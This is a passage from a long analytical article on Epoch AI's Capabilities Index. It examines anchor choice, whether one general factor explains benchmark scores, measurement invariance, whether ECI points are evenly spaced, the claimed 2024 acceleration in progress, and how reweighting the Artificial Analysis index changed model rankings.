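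Replacing the anchors with newer models would make the newest models' scores somewhat more stable and older models' scores less stable. Suppose Epoch fixed GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, and later results widened the gap between them by one point. A model at 170 would fall by 1.5 points, and GPT-4, at 126, would rise by 1.8. With the present anchors, if better results for GPT-5 widened the gap between the anchors by one point, the model at 170 would fall by 1.9 points and GPT-4 would rise by only 0.2.

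## Whether the index still measures the same thing

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability value, which has to account for its scores on everything from school arithmetic to operating a computer. Epoch AI compares this value to an IQ score. The ECI should reflect a broad ability that helps with many tasks, so a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very good in its field. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do, but they modelled capability as one number to see how well the simplest approach would work.

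A single capability index assumes that the more capable of two models should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise. If each model beats the other by a wide margin on a different kind of test, no single number can explain both results.

This matters most when the type of test changes. Early benchmarks mostly asked questions with short answers, while many newer ones set long agentic tasks. Suppose the two kinds of test require separate skills, and three models have taken both. Their question answering gives them ECI scores of 140, 145 and 150, and they score 10, 20 and 30 on a separate scale for long tasks. Linking the tests then treats 10 points on the task scale as 5 ECI points. A later model that takes only the new tests and scores 50 on the task scale gets an ECI of 160, even if it answers questions no better than the model at 150. The curve continues smoothly even though it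 tracks question answering at first and long tasks later.

### How closely different tests agree

If one ability lies behind all the scores, models that do well on one test should do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this for 17 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. It calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category (such as two coding tests) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's notes on the method swap the last two figures and count 15 benchmarks. Only the order given here fits Epoch's statement that tests agree nearly as well across categories as within them.

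The correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI are higher, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. They are partly circular, though, because each benchmark helps determine the ECI.

A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well, but not precisely. When Ho and colleagues compared the scores predicted by their fit with the actual ones, the fit explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, explaining 71% of the variation leaves a typical error of about 13 points.

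### Why steady progress makes tests look alike

Tests of unrelated skills can still correlate strongly if models improve at all of them over time. Suppose a model's skill in each of two subjects equals the usual level for its release date plus an independent deviation, typically 5 points. The usual level rises by 14 points a year, like the best ECI scores. If release dates are evenly spread, the correlation depends on the period they cover:

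correlation = variance from release dates / (variance from release dates + variance of the deviations)

| Period covered by the models | Correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 |
| 3 years | 0.85 |
| 5 years | 0.94 |

The two skills have nothing in common in any of these rows except that both improve with time.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. The research organisation METR has measured the length of tasks that models can complete, for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so far apart in time would rank in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench has results only for models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

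One way to deal with this is to remove the trend. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so for 19 models that had scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. He first used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. This sum, called the first component, captured 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis on how far each model was above or below it. The first component still captured 77%, and the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

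A model that scores high for its release date on one of these tests therefore usually does so on the others. Progress over time inflates the agreement between tests but does not fully explain it. This is good evidence of a shared ability in question answering and short programming problems, but none of the five tests involves long agentic tasks.

### Patterns in the errors

The errors in Ho and colleagues' one-number fit differ systematically between developers. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, while Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that combine text with images.

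Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar pattern across many benchmarks. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captures about half of the variation and gives similar, positive weights to the main benchmarks, so it resembles general capability. The second is only borderline significant compared with components found in random data. Its weights are positive for tests in which models do office work, operate a computer or play a factory-building game, and negative for two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values on this component are all Claude models, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

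The first component's share is much lower here than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the tests are more varied and the benchmarks newer. The true share may be lower still, because Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want versatile models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

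In a deep world, a higher ECI should predict better results even on an unfamiliar kind of task, whereas in a contingent world it does so only if developers have also worked on that kind of task. The index could then lose much of its meaning if developers began to specialise. An unusual test that no developer has trained for could help distinguish the two worlds, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

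The second component could also affect the unit of the index, because one anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has one of the highest values on that component and the other, GPT-5, has one of the lowest. New agentic tests would therefore tend to narrow the estimated gap between them, and rescaling would then raise the scores of models above GPT-5. One such change would have little effect, but if most new tests were agentic, the changes could add up instead of cancelling out.

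### Two larger studies

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether tests meant to represent paid work measure something that other tests miss. He used a 6 July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for which one organisation runs all the tests with the same harness. He kept twelve of its benchmarks and classed four as economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and two tests of conversational agents. His main analysis covers the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

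In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. He first removed the effect of release date from the scores and then looked for factors, which are underlying variables that explain why scores vary together. He counted only factors larger than 95% of those in random data of the same size. One general factor met this threshold, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

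In the predictive test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their average explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. But decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, did better with the single average.

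The two tests disagree partly because they set different standards. A factor has to explain a lot of shared variation to pass the first, while a small but consistent improvement is enough for the second. The three-factor prediction could also draw on the other three economic benchmarks, so part of its gain may come from close similarities among the four, which would tell us little about economic skills as such. Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a sharper test.

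He also measured how much of the general factor reflects release dates. He extracted three factors and compared the first one's share of the common variation before and after adjusting for date. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with an interval running from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses much more data: answers to individual questions from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It compares six possible structures behind the answers. The table shows how badly each structure fits the correlations between questions (RMSEA, where 0 is perfect) and how well it predicts held-out answers (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

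| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A single general ability predicts the answers well, but adding a specific ability for each benchmark improves both measures. Hardy and colleagues prefer this combination and conclude that a strong general factor exists but can't explain everything the benchmarks measure. Some questions were still more closely related than the combination predicted.

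Their results also show that training can improve one specific ability while weakening another, a trade-off that a single number would mostly hide. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following test and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability alone, the new order correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed within the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. The new ranking adjusts for who submitted a model and how they trained it, so we can't attribute all the changes to specific abilities. Many of these models are variants of a few base models, which makes them a poor sample of the systems that lead the ECI.

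### An index with four skills

The single scale failed more clearly when researchers outside Epoch added human test-takers to it. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. On a single scale, whoever does better on one of these tests should also do better on the other.

In August 2026 the researchers therefore built a Bayesian version of the ECI with four skills. Its formula has roughly this form:

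expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

The four values of θ are a test-taker's skills, and the values of λ determine how much each skill counts on a benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score expected from guessing. A strong skill can compensate for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

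They named the four skills after the benchmarks that depend most clearly on each.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual physics) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology questions |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

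The data are very sparse for a statistical model that estimates four skills per test-taker. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of skills. The researchers therefore constrained the statistical model to rate more expert groups of people at least as high as less expert ones on every skill. They also assumed that a new release in an AI model family is probably better than the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, but four runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently on agentic capabilities.

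The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. Part of that gain comes from tests that are easy for people and hard for models, which a single scale was bound to predict badly. The improvement for AI models alone may be considerably smaller.

The four-skill version gives no overall ranking unless someone decides how much each skill should count. Its assumption about new releases also builds some progress into the results, whereas Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about release dates. With so few scores per model, this assumption can substantially affect the results.

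Its influence is greatest on legacy question answering. The eight benchmarks that depend most clearly on this skill have no results for models released after mid-2024. The four-skill version still estimates the skill for the newest models, but those estimates come from the assumptions. The single-number ECI has the same gap in its data but doesn't show it. A 2023 model's score is based partly on old question-answering tests that nobody has given to the newest models, and the newest models' scores are based on other skills.

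### Whether a test works the same way for old and new models

Comparing models across years also requires measurement invariance, which means that two models with the same capability have the same expected score on a benchmark, whatever their release dates. The ECI assumes this by giving each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 for older models. Developers then train new models on similar tasks, which lowers the difficulty to 135 for those models. A new model with a capability of 140 now scores 73% instead of 50%. If the index still uses a difficulty of 140, the score implies a capability of 145.

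*Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI, distinguishes strong invariance from weaker forms, one of which requires only that test scores depend equally strongly on the underlying trait in both groups. For the ECI, a benchmark would then have the same slope for old and new models but possibly a different difficulty. It could still measure the distance between two new models, but not between a new model and an old one.

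One could test for invariance by splitting the models into those released before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and those released from then on. One would then fit each benchmark twice, once with the same difficulty and slope for both groups and once with separate values. If the separate values predicted held-out scores clearly better, the benchmark would not be invariant. Some benchmarks would have to keep the same values for both groups, to put the groups on a common scale.

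The test can therefore detect only differences between benchmarks. If half the benchmarks had become 5 points easier for new models, it would show that the two halves had diverged, but not which half had changed. It would not detect a change that made all of them easier by the same amount.

The groups also differ in capability, which makes it harder to check whether a test works the same way for both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the classical check requires groups matched on ability, which is hard when the grouping itself affects performance. One way to match AI models is to compare large old models with small new ones. GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, both have an ECI of about 126. If many such pairs showed the newer model doing better at mathematics and worse at factual knowledge, the tests would not work the same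 way for both generations.

Krakauer's study provides some evidence on changes over time, but from very few models. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 80% among seven models from the following months and 64% among four released since September 2024. He suggests that reasoning models have made abilities more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models can have at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variation even in random data.

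He also checked whether the component's weights changed as he added newer models. They hardly changed with the four benchmarks. When he included GPQA Diamond, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the weights by 6.4 degrees. The old and new weights still had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they described almost the same combination of tests. But most of the models were the same before and after each addition, which makes a large change unlikely.

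Zhu checked this more directly in his earlier study of AI prices, where most of the linking benchmarks he could test showed signs of such differences. In one version of his analysis, removing those benchmarks changed the estimated fall in prices far more than it changed the ranking of models. A failure of invariance can therefore distort the measured pace of change even when the order of models stays almost the same.

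### Separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by publishing separate scores for some subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering scores use the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but Epoch re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that subject alone. A model must have results on at least two of the subject's benchmarks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that subject Epoch adds 34 benchmarks and starts from a separate fit.

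A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. In Lee's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is relatively strong in software engineering (167, compared with 164 overall) and GPT-6 Astra is relatively weak (164, compared with 166 overall).

These comparisons depend on the anchors, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each subject. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet does as well in software engineering as a typical model with a general ECI of 134, while GPT-5 does as well as a typical model at 150, its own general score. A model with a general ECI of 142 that is equally good at everything would then get 130 + 20 × (142 − 134) / (150 − 134) = 140 in software engineering. It would look slightly weak in the subject only because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is strong in it.

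Because the anchors are fixed, the subject scores also can't show which subject has improved faster. If mathematical ability had risen by 30 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and software engineering by 15, rescaling would make both gains 20 points. Epoch AI says the scores can reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models moving from below its general level to above it, but not long-term differences in pace between subjects. The subject scores therefore can't show whether the rise in the general index has come to depend more on one subject than another.

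## Whether a point means the same at every level of the scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The unit is arbitrary, so the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but a steeper slope would mean that progress had sped up.

These statements require an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The Celsius scale is an interval scale for temperature, and warming a litre of water from 20 to 30 degrees takes almost exactly as much heat as warming it from 60 to 70. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is several times larger than the difference between topaz and corundum.

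In the ECI formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on any one benchmark, p / (1 − p), by the same factor wherever the model starts. With a slope of 0.2, the factor is 7.4, which takes a model from 10% to 45%, from 50% to 88%, or from 90% to 98.5%. The formula treats these as equal gains, but that doesn't show they are equal gains in capability.

### The same scores on a stretched scale

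Suppose five models appear a year apart, each scoring five ECI points higher than the last. The table also shows them on a stretched scale, where the score doubles with every five ECI points, and a squeezed scale, where each gain is half the previous one.

| Year | ECI | Stretched scale | Squeezed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 135 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 140 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 145 | 8 | 14 |
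| 5 | 150 | 16 | 15 |

Progress is steady in the first column, accelerates in the second and nearly stops in the third, but all three rank the models in the same order.

Anyone who prefers the stretched scale has to change the formula too, but the new one is just as short:

score = xⁿ / (xⁿ + dⁿ)

Here x is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the stretched scale, and n replaces the slope. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the ECI formula predicts 73% for a model at 150. On the stretched scale, the model is at 16, the benchmark is at 8 and n is 1.44, which again gives 73%. The stretched-scale formula is the Hill equation, which biochemists use to describe how a drug's effect rises with the dose.

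The two formulas give identical predictions for every model on every benchmark, so no amount of test results could distinguish them. The same is true of any other way of stretching the scale that preserves the order, provided the curves change to match. Most would need more complicated curves.

The equal spacing of ECI points therefore comes from Epoch's modelling assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, shifted along the scale and made wider or narrower. That assumption rules out the stretched scale, on which the curves are lopsided. But the curves on the stretched scale also follow a common rule, based on ratios instead of differences, and we can't tell from the scores which rule is more natural.

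The stretched scale is also plausible. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the stretched column shows approximately how the same progress would look in hours of human work.

### How much the choice of curve matters

Even if all the benchmarks must share one shape, the scores give little basis for choosing it. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores (R²), and the straight line that stops at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%. Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, slightly favoured the S-curve.

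When the evidence comes from a single benchmark, the choice between an S-curve and a straight line can change whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose the best model scores 50% one year, 75% the next and 95% the year after. On the S-curve, the gains are 1.10 and then 1.85 logits, so progress sped up by about two thirds. On the straight line, they are 25 and then 20 percentage points, so progress slowed by a fifth.

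An index built from many tests is less sensitive to which of the two curves is used, because a model that scores 95% on one test usually has a middling score on a harder one, and the curves nearly agree for middling scores. They disagree most where middling scores are scarce, usually at the top of the scale, among the newest models.

### What a defender of the scale can say

One curve shape, with only two numbers per benchmark, predicts scores fairly well on most benchmarks that have enough results, although GeoBench and SWE-bench Verified are exceptions. This is some evidence for the scale's spacing, because if the spacing were badly wrong, we might expect the curves of easy and hard benchmarks to need different shapes. But typical errors of about 10 percentage points leave room for moderate differences in shape, and the Hill equation would have exactly the same errors.

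The index also has a regular relationship with quantities not derived from it. Ho and colleagues found that it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Within families of Meta models trained with the same methods, the index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used in training.

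Both relations involve a logarithm, which weakens them as evidence for equal spacing, because on the stretched scale capability would rise as a power of compute, which is just as regular. The relation to compute also isn't the same throughout the scale. In ECI points, converted from the paper's units, ten times as much compute adds about 10 points in the first LLaMA family, 11 in Llama 2 and only 7 in Llama 3.1, whose models score higher. Each point may take more compute further up the scale, or Llama 3.1's training may have differed in a way that affects the comparison. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low Llama 3.1 value and trust it less than the other two.

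The case that a point means the same at every level is stronger when all the benchmarks have the same slope. Suppose model X scores 60% on an easy test and model Y scores 60% on a hard one. Y's advantage over X then equals the difference in difficulty between the tests. If Y also scores 80% on the easy test and a third model, Z, scores 80% on the hard one, Z's advantage over Y equals that same difference, so the two gaps are equal. This holds whatever the shape of the curve, provided that both tests have the same curve, shifted along the scale.

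Luce and Tukey (1964) generalized this kind of reasoning in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement*. They proved that two factors that jointly produce an outcome can both have interval scales if the order of the outcomes meets certain conditions. One could still describe the same gaps as equal ratios instead of equal differences, but anyone could check from the scores whether two gains offset the same increase in difficulty.

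The ECI's benchmarks don't meet this requirement because their slopes differ. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08, so a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. Which of two gains is larger can therefore depend on the test. An index limited to benchmarks with nearly equal slopes would have a better claim to equal intervals, but it would have to drop many of the tests that connect old models to new ones.

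Even that index would have an interval scale only for success on benchmark questions, not for capability. Going from 50% to 67% and going from 98% to 99% are almost equal gains in logits. Someone who checks every answer anyway benefits much more from the first, but someone who lets a model run unattended may care more about the second, because it halves the number of failures. The value of a point depends on how the model is used, which the fit does not take into account.

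### A school gap that depended on the scale

Education researchers have seen a finding depend on how a test scale spaces its scores. Many studies had reported that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children grows during the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the gap still grows when one stretches or squeezes parts of the scale without changing the order of the children.

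Without any change in the children's answers, plausible transformations of the scale reversed the growth of the gap in one of Bond and Lang's two national surveys and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that all the growth up to first grade, and part of the growth after it, probably reflected decisions about the scale.

Older pupils score higher on the scale, so stretching its upper part widens the gap among them relative to the gap among younger pupils. The same problem affects claims about the pace of AI progress, because later models score higher on the ECI.

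In later work, Bond and Lang tied each test score to the amount of education that children with that score went on to complete, so a gap between scores could be expressed as a difference in education. An AI index could similarly tie each level to an outside measure, such as the share of paid tasks that models at that level complete well enough to use. That would make the spacing between levels meaningful for paid work, though not for every other purpose.

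Measuring the gap between models in months avoids this problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March with 158.6, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. That delay would be the same on the stretched and squeezed scales, although the gap in points would change.

### The speed-up of 2024

The best-known claim about the pace of progress on the index is that it nearly doubled in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models, estimating from the data where the lines met. The slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 raw units a year (about 8 ECI points) to 0.689 (about 16), a ratio of 1.95. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, they found a possible acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

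Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 90%, again dating it to April 2024, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both measures sped up at roughly the same time, but by different amounts.

The record scores alone can't show whether progress sped up after April 2024 or whether points higher on the scale represent less capability. The best score almost always rises, so the records set after that date are also the ones above about 128 points. If each point above 128 represented half as much capability as a point below it, the same data would show no acceleration.

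Smaller models allow a rough check because they reached the same levels later. The table lists models with 27 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each scoring higher than the one before. The scores come from Epoch's September data.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 106.9 | – |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 15 |
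| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | 11 |

These models gained about 12 points a year up to June 2024 and 11 a year afterwards, and did not speed up as they passed 128 points. A simpler reading is that the spacing is similar on both sides of 128 and that the acceleration came from the leading models, not from the scale. The scale could instead be stretched above 128, but then these models' real progress must have slowed at just the point where the stretch would hide it. The evidence is thin, with five models from three developers, and the 90% interval for LLaMA-33B alone is 13 points wide.

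The pace before the break is also poorly known. In the September data, the best score rose from 126.2 to 127.6 in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. That is about 1.3 points a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 for the period before the break. GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when it was released, so a trend that starts with it looks almost flat, while one that includes weaker earlier models looks much steeper. The estimated acceleration therefore depends on which model the trend starts from, even if a point means the same at every level of the scale.

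A change in the mix of tests could also produce a break. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Suppose reasoning improves steadily by 16 points a year and factual knowledge by 8. An index that gives knowledge three quarters of the weight rises by 10 points a year. If new tests reverse the weights, it rises by 14, an acceleration of 40% even though neither skill has sped up. In this example, the index's growth rate would double only if it switched from measuring only knowledge to measuring only reasoning. A changed mix could therefore explain part of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it.

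METR's result supports the claim less than an independent measure would. METR's longer tasks also require many correct steps in a row, so they may favour reasoning models for the same reason the newer benchmarks do.

### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration soon after it began. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores away from the floor and ceiling. They then fitted two lines and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

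With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise rose from half the normal level to four times the normal level. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

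The true rate of false alarms may be higher, because the simulations cover noise but not selective testing or a shift towards subjects that suit the newest models. The simulated models differ in only one capability and take their tests at random, and the kind of test never changes.

Real scores show how easily a break can appear. Epoch describes the record scores since September 2024 as a straight line rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. From OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5 the pace was 14.8 points a year, and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 it was 14.9. But someone who starts with o1 and puts the break at GPT-5 Pro gets a different story:

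| Period | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 Pro (December 2024 to October 2025) | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (October 2025 to April 2026) | 11.4 | 21 |

That is a ratio of 2.2, larger than the one for 2024, even though the series looks straight as a whole. o1 was somewhat above the line and GPT-5 Pro somewhat below it, and over periods this short those deviations are enough to produce the ratio.

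Anthropic had the same difficulty with its internal version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the company's results, reports that the slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model was used as the breakpoint.

The comparison with models without reasoning has a different weakness, which is that the two groups' scores hardly overlap. The record scores of models without reasoning run from 126 to 138 points, and those of reasoning models run from 137 to 162. The ratio of 14 to 6 therefore again depends on points being worth the same in the upper and lower parts of the scale.

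### A score above the trend

GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly scored 174 points in late 2026, above the earlier trend. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The score reportedly rested only on tests that Epoch had run itself.

A straight line fitted to the thirteen record scores from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 is within about 2 points of each of them and reaches about 168 in mid-November. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September, was within a point of the line. GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 6 points above it, a level the line reaches five months later.

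The departure is less striking given the uncertainty in the scores. Intervals widen above GPT-5, so an interval around 174 could plausibly extend down to 169 or 170. A score based on fewer tests should have an even wider interval. Part of the difference may also reflect a change of method, because the line comes from Epoch's September data and the new score probably comes from the later Bayesian fit.

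The choice of tests could matter just as much. Epoch itself had run five of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data: three in mathematics (FrontierMath, the hardest level of the MATH problems, and the OTIS problems), plus GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch has changed its tests since then, but if the set it runs itself is still weighted towards mathematics, a model that is especially good at mathematics will score higher on that set than on the full index.

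Suppose a model does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 176 and as well in everything else as one at 166. It scores 169 if mathematics has 30% of the influence on its score, and 172 if mathematics has 60%. That 3-point difference is half of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the trend. GPT-6 Astra was already stronger in mathematics than in everything else.

OpenAI's own results for professional work suggest a smaller improvement than the 8-point difference reported between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, a set of projects in fields such as consulting and finance. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, gains of this size correspond to about 1 to 3 ECI points, depending on the slope. They would correspond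 to more near a ceiling, and two tests chosen by the developer are not conclusive. But the results are consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra having improved more on the subjects Epoch tests itself than on office work.

Epoch could separate the two explanations by recalculating the earlier record scores using only the same tests. If GPT-6 Astra's score also rose by several points, most of the apparent jump would come from the selection of tests. If it stayed near 166, GPT-6.2 Astra's advance on those tests would be unusually large, and results from outside benchmarks would show whether it extends to other kinds of work.

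## Comparing versions of an index and rival indices

On 3 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Six days later the two models were tied, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index's tests.

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of test results. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66 points, its highest score until then. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the company's score for Astra as 61. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives both models 53. The ECI puts Astra ahead, 166 to 164, so the order of the two models depends on both the index and its version.

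### How new tests closed the gap

On 4 September, version 4.2 of the index removed GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis considered saturated. It added AA-Briefcase, in which models work on office projects with thousands of source files, and GDP.pdf, which contains questions about long professional documents. A few days later, version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced τ³-Banking, a test of conversational agents, with AutomationBench-AA, which covers business workflows across several applications.

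The weights changed as well. Those for version 4.1.1 come from the June announcement of version 4.1 by Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Weight in version 4.1.1 | Weight in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 20% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | – |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 12% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual knowledge) | 8% | 10% |
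| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 6% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5% |

Fable 5.1's index score fell by 13 points, mainly because harder tests replaced easier ones. It scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At a weight of 10%, this swap alone lowers the index score by 0.10 × (91.4 − 52.0) = 3.9 points. Fable 5.1 scored only 26.2% on GDP.pdf, and moving a tenth of the weight to that test from a set on which it averaged 66 lowers the index score by another 4 points.

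Astra lost less because it did better than Fable 5.1 on several of the new tests. It led by about 7 percentage points on both GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is worth 1.4 index points in total. Artificial Analysis also halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Fable 5.1 had the highest score. The published results don't cover every test for both models, so they can't account for the whole change.

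GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tied at 61 points on version 4.1.1 of the index. Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Part of version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's advantage over Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 41 percentage points | 2.1 points |
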